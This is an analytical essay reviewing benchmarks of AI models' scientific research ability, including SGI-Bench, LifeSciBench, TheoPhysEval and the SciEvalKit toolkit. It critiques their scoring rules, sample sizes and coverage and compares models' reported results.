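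Putting the right actions in random order would score 50% on average, because each pair is equally likely to be in either order. The best model in the benchmark scored only about 35.5%, but it is unlikely that every model orders laboratory steps worse than chance. The designers report that models also left out essential steps and added unnecessary ones. The formula is defined for two sequences of the same length and has no term for missing or extra actions, so the scoring must handle them separately, most likely by giving such protocols little or no credit.

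The meaning of a sequence similarity score depends on how protocols with a wrong set of actions are scored. If they scored zero and the others averaged 0.9, a result of 35.5% would mean that about four in ten protocols had the right actions, mostly in the right order. Under a different rule, the same result could mean that the order was poor. Sequence similarity alone therefore can't show whether models struggle to choose the steps or to arrange them.

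In the designers' example of a failed protocol, which is more informative than the score, o4-mini had to plan a study of why some lung cancer patients respond to a type of immunotherapy. The reference protocol takes blood at several times and processes each sample separately so that researchers can track changes in the patient's immune cells. The plan from o4-mini took blood only once, so although every step was a normal laboratory procedure, the study could not have explained why some patients respond.

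### Ideas and their templates

For idea generation, a model must give a core idea, the steps to carry it out, their order, the data, the measures of success and the expected outcome. The designers score the plan for effectiveness, novelty, detail and feasibility. Half of each score comes from model judges, who compare the plan with one written by an expert. Three judges vote twice each, and the share of the six votes that the model wins is its win rate. The other half comes from a calculation:

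- for effectiveness, the share of three to five expert-chosen keywords that appear in the plan, in the same or similar words;
- for novelty, how much the text differs from earlier work;
- for detail, whether all six parts are present, with a penalty for repetition;
- for feasibility, how closely the steps match a diagram of the essential steps that experts drew up for that research direction.

Plans that resemble the expert's score higher on the keywords and the diagram. A copy of the expert's plan would contain every keyword and, if that plan followed the diagram exactly, match every step. The judges would presumably split their votes between two identical plans, so the copy would score (100 + 50)/2 = 75 for both effectiveness and feasibility. If a model found a better method and won all six votes, but used only one of four keywords and matched 10% of the diagram, it would score lower, with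 62.5 for effectiveness and 55 for feasibility.

The designers reason that a plan is infeasible if it doesn't resemble accepted workflows. That is a reasonable warning sign but a poor definition of infeasibility, since new methods often depart from accepted workflows. The definition also conflicts with the novelty score, which rises with distance from earlier work.

GPT-5 had the best average, 55.40, with 76.08 for novelty and 85.72 for detail but only 18.87 for feasibility. The designers say that models propose original ideas but omit what a researcher would need to carry them out, such as where the data would come from or which algorithm to use. This may well be true of many of the plans, but the feasibility scores are weak evidence for it, because all 24 models scored between 14 and 23, and the small Qwen3-8B, one of the weakest models overall, scored 20.58, higher than GPT-5. A plausible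 explanation is that nearly every plan lost marks for differing from the diagram, whether or not it would have worked.

Training can raise a model's novelty score without rewarding ideas for being true or workable. In a separate experiment, the designers trained Qwen3-8B further on idea generation, rewarding it for a correct format and for text that differed enough from four related papers found online. The model earned the novelty reward when its text's average similarity to those papers fell below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Its novelty score rose from 49.36 to 62.06, above Gemini 3 Pro's 59.41. The designers see this as a sign that scientific ability can grow while a model is in use, although they warn that rewarding novelty alone may produce implausible ideas.

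### The combined score

The SGI-Score is the unweighted average of a model's scores on the five sets. Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first in December 2025, scored (18.48 + 39.68 + 36.64 + 32.45 + 41.92)/5 = 33.83.

| Model | SGI-Score | Wet | Ideas | Reasoning | Dry | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.83 | 32.45 | 39.68 | 41.92 | 36.64 | 18.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.16 | 30.15 | 43.20 | 37.80 | 35.79 | 13.84 |
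| Qwen3-Max | 31.97 | 33.62 | 39.83 | 37.80 | 33.21 | 15.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.45 | 36.63 | 36.49 | 38.49 | 34.32 | 11.32 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31.09 | 17.50 | 55.03 | 39.18 | 28.04 | 15.72 |
| GPT-5 | 30.84 | 16.31 | 55.40 | 38.14 | 29.89 | 14.47 |

The average mixes three rates of fully correct answers with a similarity score and a score based half on judges' votes, so 33.83 is not a percentage. The main results include no scores for human scientists, although the definition of SGI sets human proficiency as the standard. Qwen3-Max's row combines scores from two models, because its reasoning score comes from a related version that can read images.

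Equal weights also give a lot of influence to the wet experiments, which are the smallest set and have the least clear scoring rule. Each of the 68 experiments counts almost five times as much as a deep research question. GPT-4.1 ranks above the much newer GPT-5.2 Pro only because it scored twice as high on this set. Without the wet experiments, GPT-5.2 Pro would lead with an average of 34.49, just ahead of GPT-5 (34.48) and Gemini 3 Pro (34.18).

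Chance could also explain Gemini 3 Pro's 1.7-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard error formula for right-or-wrong items applies to deep research, dry experiments and reasoning, and those three sets alone give Gemini 3 Pro's total a margin of about 1.8 points either way. An item-by-item comparison might still separate the two models.

Later results are sparse. The project's page, InternScience's *SGI-Bench* (2025), has an update from June 2026, but its leaderboard still lists Gemini 3 Pro first and includes no model newer than GPT-5.2 Pro. HLE scores rose so far in roughly the same period that these SGI-Bench scores are a poor guide to current models.

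The clearest sign of progress is an agent described in *InternAgent-1.5* (2026). It runs on Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini and repeatedly plans, gathers information and refines its answer. The agent scored 37.74% on deep research, twice Gemini 3 Pro's own result, and 58.11 on ideas, slightly above GPT-5. The large gain on deep research suggests that much of the models' difficulty came from how they searched.

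The agent's result warrants caution because it dates from February, when anyone could read the questions online. InternScience put them behind a login on 2 June 2026 to stop agents from finding them by web search. This agent could have found them that way, though nothing indicates that it did.

### How much of the cycle the tasks cover

The limitations section of the SGI-Bench paper describes the benchmark's four stages as probes for different components of inquiry. This is more accurate than the paper's claim that the benchmark evaluates models across "the full spectrum of scientific cognition", because no task leads into another. A model doesn't use what it found in the literature to form an idea, and nobody carries out the protocol it writes. People have already chosen the problem, collected the background and decided where each stage begins and ends.

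This matters because errors accumulate in real projects. A model that succeeded at each of the four stages 70% of the time would average 70%, but it would complete all four only 24% of the time. But a scientist who gets an absurd result can go back and find the mistake, which improves the odds. Separate tasks can't measure either effect. Averaging also lets strength in one stage make up for weakness in another, whereas the definition of SGI requires all four.

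*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* attributes most of these limits to the need for reproducible scores. The deep research questions have short answers because experts would have to mark full reports. The benchmark asks for research methods instead of open-ended hypotheses because even modest agreement between judges on hypotheses would take extensive expert review. It uses code completion and protocol writing instead of whole programs and real experiments to keep conditions the same for every model. Multiple choice allows automatic marking, though the paper acknowledges that it leaves little room for different lines of reasoning.

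These are good reasons, and a benchmark that needed a panel of professors for every answer would rarely be run. But the same choices remove much of what makes research difficult. The model chooses from a list of permitted actions, so it never has to think of a technique that isn't listed. The function descriptions specify which quantities to calculate, so it doesn't have to decide that either. The designers say that their list of laboratory actions is an early version and that a realistic one would need a large standard library drawn from real protocols. The dry experiments are also limited to Python.

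The designers also point out that their tasks mostly go from theory to test, starting with existing literature and moving towards an experiment. Discoveries can also start with an unexpected observation, as penicillin did with a contaminated dish, but SGI-Bench has no tasks of that kind. It also has none that require a model to combine disciplines or assess the risks of an experiment.

### A ladder from literacy to discovery

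*HiSciBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, has 8,735 items in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, geography and astronomy. The team arranged them in five levels, from basic knowledge to what they call scientific discovery. They report each level separately, which avoids the problems of a single average.

| Level | Task | Items | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
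| 1. Literacy | multiple-choice questions from *SuperGPQA* | 1,200 | 69.17% correct |
| 2. Parsing | transcribing and translating pages of papers | 1,258 | 67.61 and 43.29 for overlap with a reference text |
| 3. Questions on a paper | answering from its text and figures, sometimes in another language | 6,143 | 63% to 86% correct, depending on the format |
| 4. Literature review | writing a review of a given topic | 60 | 4.99 out of 5 for content; 19.3% of references verifiable |
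| 5. Discovery | writing a program to analyse scientific data | 74 | 24.75% solved |

The main result is that scores fall from 69% at the lowest level to 25% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues infer that current models are better as stores of knowledge than as active research assistants. The fall is real, but the lowest level uses multiple-choice questions while the highest requires programs that work from beginning to end, and scores do not fall steadily across the levels in between. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65% on literacy (level 1), 96% on questions about a paper whose text it was given (level 3), and 14% on discovery. Level 3 was much easier for that model than level 1, presumably because the text contains the answer.

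The benchmark's claims about research rest on its top two levels, which contain only 134 items, about 1.5% of the total. GPT-5's percentages at level 5 correspond to 19 solved tasks out of 74, and DeepSeek R1's to 16. (The text gives the number of tasks as 67, but the percentages fit 74.) A difference of three tasks is weak evidence that GPT-5 is the better model.

Some of the reference answers also come from doubtful sources. The team produced the reference translations with Google Translate, so the translation score measures agreement with Google Translate, and a model that translated a technical term better would lose marks. A Qwen model wrote the cross-language questions at level 3, of which people checked 20%, and other Qwen models were among those tested.

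Model judges gave GPT-5's literature reviews almost full marks for coverage, structure, relevance, synthesis and critical analysis. But the team could verify fewer than one in five of the references, and only 2.6% had accurate details such as authors and year. General-purpose models had invented most of their unverifiable references. SurveyX, a system built to write literature reviews, had a lower content score of 4.61, but the team could verify 71.4% of its references.

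A judge that reads only the review will reward fluent writing even if its sources are invented, so there is reason to be wary of the judges' votes in SGI-Bench's idea scores too. A model that has to cite from memory will make more mistakes than one that can look papers up, so the result is less damning than it looks.

The discovery tasks come from an earlier benchmark, ScienceAgentBench. The model receives a scientific problem, data files and some expert knowledge, and writes a Python program whose output must meet set criteria. This is more work than filling in a function in SGI-Bench, and is close to what many scientists do every day. It still falls short of discovery, because an expert has chosen the question and already has a solution.

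The team describes two quite ordinary failures. In one, the model had to map access to bus stops together with poverty, population density and car ownership. It processed the data correctly but drew three separate maps instead of one map with several layers. In the other, it had to count five-year warm spells above 280 kelvin (about 7°C) at each place on Earth over 240 years. This second failure looks very much like a coding mistake, although Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to a gap in scientific understanding. The program checked the temperatures along the wrong axis of the data, so it counted a warm spell only if every latitude from pole to pole was above 280 kelvin at once. The resulting map was all zeros. The tropics are warmer than 280 kelvin every year, so a look at the map would have revealed the error.

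## Problems taken from researchers' own work

SGI-Bench starts from a theory of inquiry and collects tasks to fit it. Other designers turn parts of scientists' current or recently finished work into questions, which makes it easier to argue that a right answer would be useful. Scores on these questions are very uneven. In autumn 2026, one model solved almost every problem in a set of physics calculations but earned only two fifths of the marks on a set of decisions about which experiment to run next.

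### Projects split into scenarios

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, built a benchmark from research projects that experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics considered worthwhile. The experts split each project into scenarios, which are tasks that several projects can share. For example, a chemist looking for a new way to make the malaria drug artemisinin has to predict the products of reactions and identify compounds from their nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which help show how the atoms in a molecule are connected. The experts then wrote or collected questions for each scenario, and a panel had to agree that each question was valid and had the right answer. The resulting benchmark, Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), has 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios.

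The individual questions are often further from research than this design suggests. The contributors filled templates with entries from open databases where they could, using sources such as reactions from US patents or proteins from the UniProt catalogue. Asking where in the cell a protein ends up is realistic, because biologists need to know this, but the protein in the question may not have mattered to anyone's project. The contributors also adapted some chemistry questions from GPQA, one of the exams that the paper criticises as detached from research. They wrote questions by hand mainly for scenarios without a suitable database, such as laboratory techniques.

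| Field | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 0.71 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Materials | 486 | 0.75 | GPT-5 |
| Physics | 163 | 0.60 | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 had scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, and Song and colleagues take the gap as evidence that skill at exams does not carry over to discovery. But part of the gap may arise because the models seem to have answered without software. Some scenarios ask for inferences that even experts need software to make, such as the spin state of a metal atom from a compound's structure alone. The reference answers for many molecular properties came from RDKit, a standard chemistry program that a working chemist would also run.

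Each field's score here is the average of its scenario scores, so a question in a small set counts for more than one in a large set, as in the SGI-Score. Each of the 5 chemistry questions about infrared spectra counts almost 12 times as much as each of the 58 about molecular properties.

The averages also hide big differences between scenarios. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to simpler ones that could make it) but 0.23 on finding structures from NMR spectra. The gap is too wide for "chemistry" to be a useful label for what the model could do, although some of it comes from the question format. Many of the retrosynthesis questions were multiple choice, with wrong options taken from unrelated kinds of reaction. The NMR questions required the complete structure, with partial credit for a similar molecule.

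### More reasoning, and the same mistakes

Letting a model reason before it answers clearly helped in some scenarios. In one, the model must decide whether a molecule satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a rough guide to whether a drug will work when swallowed. The rule sets limits on four quantities, so working through it step by step should help. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, got all 20 questions right, while DeepSeek V3.1, which does not, got 13.

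Adding still more reasoning helped much less. When Song and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high, its score went from 0.70 to 0.69 in biology, 0.74 to 0.75 in materials and 0.58 to 0.60 in physics. Chemistry rose more, from 0.53 to 0.60, but some scenarios have so few questions that this could be luck. They also found GPT-5 only slightly better than its predecessor o3, and "significantly" worse on eight scenarios, which they define as a difference of more than 0.075. In a scenario of 20 questions, a difference of two questions exceeds that threshold.

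Models from different companies tended to fail on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the scenario scores of GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all correlated with each other at above 0.8. This is weak evidence of shared flaws, since picking an option is easier than drawing a molecule for any model. Stronger evidence is that all four made the same mistake on 4 of the 22 questions about how to make metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials.

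Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data explains this pattern. Wrong reference answers would also produce it, so those four questions deserve the kind of recheck that *SuperGPQA* gave such cases. On either explanation, a majority vote among the models would gain few marks.

The team also collected the two questions in each scenario that the top models did worst on, 86 in all. Scores on this subset were below 0.12. GPT-5 Pro, which costs 12 times as much to run, correctly answered nine of the questions that the other four models all missed. Extended reasoning probably accounts for some of that, but GPT-5 Pro also had an advantage because the questions weren't selected using its results.

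### Letting the model run a search

The other half of SDE gives models eight whole projects. In each one the model proposes hypotheses, a program tests them, and the model uses the results to propose better ones.

| Project | What the model proposes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis planning | a route from purchasable ingredients to a target molecule | worse than established planning software |
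| Molecule design | structures with desired properties | strong |
| Metal complexes | a metal atom with other molecules attached | three models found the best candidate |
| Crystals | new, stable crystal structures | better than many specialised generators |
| Proteins | altered sequences that work better | strong |
| Gene editing | genes to disturb in the next experiment | strong |
| Equations | formulas that fit data from a changing system | better than PySR, a standard program |
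| Ising model | the lowest-energy arrangement of many small magnets | only DeepSeek R1 beat a simple evolutionary search |

In the metal complex project, the model searches for the complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts its electrons. It starts with a pool of complexes and their computed scores, then alters a candidate, combines two or invents a new one. A program scores the proposals and keeps the best of the old and new candidates in the pool, and the cycle repeats. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best of 1.37 million possible complexes within 100 proposals. A random selection of 100 would include it about once in 14,000 attempts.

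Yet no model had done well on SDE's questions about such complexes. Song and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't strictly need precise knowledge of how structure determines properties. The ability to identify which changes are improving the result seems to matter more, along with some serendipity.

That may be right, but the questions and the project also test different knowledge. The questions cover oxidation states, spin states and redox potentials. Polarisability tends to rise with the size of a molecule and with how loosely it holds its electrons, so a rough rule about what to attach to the metal could help a search a lot, but it wouldn't help determine a spin state. There are also only 10 questions on the properties of complexes and 8 on redox potentials.

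In synthesis planning, by contrast, models that scored well on questions about single reactions struggled to produce valid multi-step routes. The older GPT-4o did best, mainly because GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 more often wrote molecules in invalid notation partway through a route. The single-reaction questions had let the models choose a sensible step from a list, so they had not needed to write valid steps or make them fit together.

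The projects require the model to use the result of one step in the next, which SGI-Bench does not test. They are still searches in which people have defined the candidates, the number to improve and the program that computes it. Song and colleagues used only one search method and four current models, and no model came first in all eight projects. They present the scenario scores as a table in which a researcher can look up one task, which seems more useful than ranking the models.

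### Research tasks with rubrics

Within a year, OpenAI has published three benchmarks built on scientists' work. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, which has more than 700 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, 160 of them public. Former olympiad medallists and national coaches helped write the 100 public Olympiad questions, which have short answers. Scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the 60 public Research tasks, each meant to resemble part of a project. GPT-5 grades the responses, and a Research response passes if it earns at least 7 of the 10 points on its rubric.

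At launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research tasks. The Research score is low partly because of the pass mark, since a model that earned 6.5 points on every task would score zero. With only 60 tasks, the score also has a wide margin of error, about 11 percentage points either way. OpenAI had discarded some tasks that its internal models solved, so it expects the results to be somewhat biased against its models.

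One sample task shows how much a rubric can depend on a particular piece of research. The task is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel phthalocyanine, a kind of dye, affects its properties, and what method of synthesis makes the change possible. A response earns one of the ten points if it describes a specific reaction using a thiolate (a sulphur compound) and explains why potassium or caesium salts behave differently from sodium ones. A chemist could reason well about the dye's electrons and propose another plausible synthesis without earning that point. The task therefore seems to test knowledge of one published study more than the ability to do new research.

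OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (June 2026) describes a larger set that covers only the life sciences. OpenAI surveyed practising scientists about the work they do most often and sorted the replies into seven workflows, such as analysing data, designing molecules or experiments, and translation (carrying laboratory findings towards the clinic). 173 scientists with experience in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies wrote 750 tasks, phrased like requests to a knowledgeable colleague. More than half require the model to use at least one attached figure, table, sequence file or other source.

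Each task went through at least two rounds of expert review. The rubrics are much more detailed than FrontierScience's, with about 25 criteria per task, and a response needs 70% of the marks to pass. A separate group of 453 reviewers then judged the finished tasks, and more than 96% agreed that they were realistic, well grounded and useful.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. The results for GPT-Rosalind vary a great deal with the kind of task:

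| Tasks | GPT-Rosalind's pass rate |
|---|---|
| Scientific communication (9 tasks) | 71.1% |
| Translation | 57.7% |
| Design, optimisation and prediction | 30.7% |
| Analysis | 30.3% |
| Text only | 45.1% |
| With attached files or links | 28.1% |
| Answer is a sequence or structure | 24.0% |
| Answer is a number | 14.8% |

Nine tasks are too few to show that the model is good at scientific communication. The drop on tasks with attachments was measured across hundreds of tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed a similar drop. OpenAI traced it to trouble with complex figures and long sequence files. Numerical answers leave less room for partial success, but this strictness is reasonable because one wrong letter in a DNA order is a real problem for a biologist.

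GPT-Rosalind often came close to passing. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the marks but passed less than a fifth of the time. It typically found relevant evidence but missed a constraint or left a calculation incomplete. Such an answer is more useful to an expert, who might spot the gap in a minute, than to a student, who might order the materials without noticing it.

### Raw data from the bench

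OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. OpenAI prepared its 100 tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The tasks use raw data, including photographs of gels and bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, because the charts and images that scientists choose for their papers leave out much of the ambiguity of laboratory work. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press report on the release, the agent has to read the data, notice errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

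GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% of the available marks at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 23-point gain between two models from one company is large, even with only 100 tasks.

Astra still makes mistakes that a careful technician would hope to avoid. In one task it had to choose a bacterial colony using the results of PCR, which copies a stretch of DNA so that its length shows up as a band on a gel. Astra correctly told two patterns of bands apart, but matched them to the wrong experimental identities and picked the wrong colony. In another task it had to count the colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. DeepTech深科技 reports that OpenAI itself cautions that a higher score does not make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

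Astra's total was also more accurate than its marks on the plate, because the colonies it missed and the ones it marked by mistake partly cancelled out. A scorer who checked only the total, with some tolerance, could have passed a plate that Astra read badly.

### Unpublished physics calculations

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts across theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could supply. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed the conditions of a calculation in one of their recent papers. The 50 problems are therefore new but not momentous, and similar to what a supervisor might give a student starting research.

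One problem is to calculate the Page time of a model black hole in four dimensions, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A published paper had solved a similar case in five dimensions. A physicist would have to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, with special care at the end points, where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, two of the weaker systems tested, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

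The team made every answer numerical to avoid arguments over equivalent formulas. In a problem about hypothetical particles called axions, for example, they gave the particle's mass and speed, among other values, and asked for the resulting rate. Unlike the designers of HLE and SGI-Bench, they did not remove problems that AI could solve.

Each agent attempted all the problems once with web search and once without, and could run code both times.

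| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 at list price |

Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved, plus three that Opus missed. If two equally good agents differed on three problems, the same agent would solve all three about a quarter of the time, so Astra's lead over Opus could be due to chance. Both are clearly ahead of the other agents.

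Most agents did about as well without web search, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. GLM did better without search, largely because in its run with search it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems. The error carried through to later answers and lost it several marks.

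The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra was right every time. If there had been five such problems, an unchecked answer key would have given Astra 88% instead of 98%, and the missing ten points would have looked like a limit on its ability. Such errors matter more now than when models scored 40%, because they can account for most of the marks a strong model loses. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and also found broken evaluations, along with scores close to the ceiling.

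The one problem that no agent solved gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. Its solution also relies on a slightly loose reading of the question. Chandra and colleagues defend this by arguing that researchers often have to work from imprecise data.

A model can reach the correct number through an unsound derivation. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades each part of a physics problem with a rubric. On 63 problems that ask for the derivation of published results, the five models tested completely solved between 49% and 68%. On 43 problems that change the theoretical conditions, the range was 19% to 74% without outside sources. Tools helped four of the models complete more of these, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. These scores are not directly comparable with Astra's 98%, since the models and problems differ, but they suggest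 that grading only the final number somewhat overstates how well models solve physics problems.

### What one science score would hide

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs, has 20 tasks built from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and must commit to the next step. Graders compare its choice with the laboratory's, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, each with a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. The laboratory's decision is not always the best one available, so the models may have lost some marks for choosing sensible alternatives.

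On the three sets, Astra scored 98% for physics calculations, 67% for reading raw laboratory data and 41% for choosing the next experiment. The average of 69% does not show how much these results differ, and leaving out physics would lower it to 54%. Like the SGI-Score, the average also combines different measures, in this case problems solved and marks earned.

The same difficulty arises within a single benchmark. About 53% of LifeSciBench tasks have attachments, and GPT-Rosalind's overall score of 36.1% is the weighted average of its pass rates on tasks with and without them. Its score would have been nearer 28% if every task had attachments, and about 45% if none did. Biology doesn't determine the right proportion, so a company that wants help reading papers and one that wants help with sequencing data should look at different rows of the table.

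### Conclusions from 2025 that no longer hold

Song and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that larger models and longer reasoning were bringing smaller gains on discovery tasks. One of their main findings was that models seemed to be approaching a plateau, though they added that progress had not stalled. That finding no longer describes scientific tasks in general. Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 23 points on BioBasicsBench, much more than any gain they saw between GPT-5's medium and high settings. Their best physics score, 0.60, is also a poor guide to what models can now calculate, although Astra used tools and nobody has reported its score on the SDE questions.

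FrontierScience has also dated quickly. In October 2026 Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported that a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 61% on it, and 72% after training on their synthetic physics problems. Both scores are presumably for the benchmark's Olympiad questions, on which GPT-5.2 had the top score, 77%, ten months earlier. The claim that no model leads everywhere looks weaker within theoretical physics, where Astra solved every problem that its rivals solved, but it may well still hold across the sciences.

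The unevenness that Song and colleagues found persists, and people still need to choose the problem. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are not good at switching to a related, easier problem when the original proves too hard, and that the new problems the agents suggest tend to dwell on uninteresting details. The physicists base this on their own experience, which they admit they can't quantify. LabBench offers some measured support from biology. Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge.

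## Evaluation toolkits and the choice of what to cover

Each benchmark described so far comes with its own prompts, code and grading rules. An evaluation toolkit brings many benchmarks into one system. A toolkit's maintainers choose which benchmarks to include, and so decide which parts of science it tests.

*SciEvalKit* (2025) introduced a toolkit for evaluating scientific general intelligence. It came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which released SGI-Bench in the same month. The toolkit combines 23 existing benchmarks, and its first leaderboard gives scores for 14 of them.

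### From a benchmark's files to a score

The software has four layers. The dataset layer loads a benchmark's questions, images and answers and turns each item into a prompt. The inference layer sends the prompt to a model running on the tester's machines or a company's servers and collects the reply. The evaluation layer scores the replies, and the report layer saves the replies, logs and scores as files that other people can check.

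To add a benchmark, a researcher writes two functions. The first, `build_prompt()`, turns an item into an ordered list of labelled pieces, such as a paragraph of text followed by an image. The second, `evaluate()`, takes the saved replies and returns scores. A model needs only one function, `generate()`, which accepts such a list and returns a reply, so a new benchmark works immediately with every model.

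Researchers decide what `evaluate()` does, so one pipeline can include very different kinds of scoring. For multiple-choice questions, simple rules look for the chosen letter, and a model judge is used if they fail. The toolkit took this approach from VLMEvalKit, an older toolkit for models that read images. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reproduces the VLMEvalKit judge's instructions, which are to name the option closest to the reply, or to answer Z if none is close. For SciCode, a benchmark of research programming, the toolkit runs the model's program on unit tests. For open-ended answers, a judge decides whether the meaning is right.

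SciEvalKit's default judge differs between benchmarks. According to its *Quick Start*, a version of GPT-4o judges some benchmarks, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judges hypothesis generation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges AstroVisBench, an astronomy programming benchmark, and is also one of the models tested on it. Testers can change most of these judges with a single option.

Two other settings make scores less comparable, even within the shared pipeline. A model's own prompt template overrides the benchmark's, so two models in one table may have received differently worded prompts. Testers can also exclude items on which a run failed. If a model returns nothing on 10 of 100 items and answers 60 of the rest correctly, it scores 60% if failures count as wrong and 67% if they are excluded.

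### Seven capabilities and six disciplines

The designers sort their benchmarks by seven capabilities and six disciplines. Three of the capabilities involve images: perception (recognising things in them), understanding (extracting scientific information from them) and reasoning (combining them with text over several steps). The other four are knowledge, code generation, symbolic reasoning (working with equations and units) and hypothesis generation. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* sorts its datasets by the same six disciplines, whereas SGI-Bench has ten.

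Together they make a grid of 42 cells. The numbers here count the benchmarks in each cell:

| Capability | Astronomy | Chemistry | Earth science | Life science | Materials | Physics | Several disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image perception | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Image understanding | – | – | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Image reasoning | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Knowledge | – | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | – | – |
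| Code generation | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Symbolic reasoning | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |
| Hypothesis generation | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |

Single-discipline benchmarks fill only 11 of the 42 cells. The three multidisciplinary ones fill 13 more, some only thinly, and 18 are empty. Some of the gaps probably matter little, since few biologists do much symbolic derivation. The lack of any benchmark for knowledge of physics or astronomy is harder to excuse. So is the lack of any test of whether a model can recognise the parts of a chemical diagram, a skill the paper itself gives as an example of what science demands.

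Astronomy and materials science each have one benchmark of their own, and hypothesis generation has one in total. The image perception score comes from SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans. The sample question asks what kind of scan an image is, and the answer is "CT". A high score for "scientific multimodal perception" is therefore evidence that a model can read medical images, but weak evidence that it can read microscopy or telescope data.

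The leaderboard has no column for mathematics or neuroscience. It also has no tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, though the designers plan to add an agent track.

The designers had five criteria for admitting a benchmark. It had to use real scientific content and not rely on rote memory, and experts had to have checked its questions, solutions and scoring. Together, the selected benchmarks had to span the capabilities and include varied formats and kinds of data. The last criterion was recognition, for example through publication at a leading conference or by a reputable research group.

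These criteria are sensible, but the last one favours subjects that already have well-known benchmarks, which may be why 12 of the 23 benchmarks test knowledge and half of those are in life science. The designers also seem to have applied the first criterion loosely. A sample question from TRQA, a biomedical benchmark, asks what stage of development drugs against a particular protein have reached and which drugs they are, and the answer, "Phase I; BI 474121", is a fact that can be looked up.

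Much of the overall score depends on hypothesis generation, which is tested with a benchmark from *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues used language models to break 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines into a research question, a survey of earlier work, the "inspirations" that suggested the new idea, and the hypothesis. Experts checked the breakdowns of 62 papers and found no errors in 82% of them. The full benchmark has three tasks: finding the inspirations among other papers, composing a hypothesis from them, and ranking hypotheses. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that did all three perfectly would have solved the whole of discovery.

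The sample in *SciEvalKit* covers only the second task. The model must say where dust in the early universe came from, given a paper about dust forming in supernovae and the title of another about dust from ageing stars. The reference hypothesis is that supernovae and ageing stars both contributed. The model doesn't have to find those papers, which was arguably the creative part.

The paper's appendix describes the benchmark differently, as 1,000 tasks in writing papers and 200 in writing peer reviews. The appendix cites *ResearchTown* (2024), a simulator of research communities, so the discrepancy probably comes from a mix-up between two projects with similar names.

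### How the set-up changes a score

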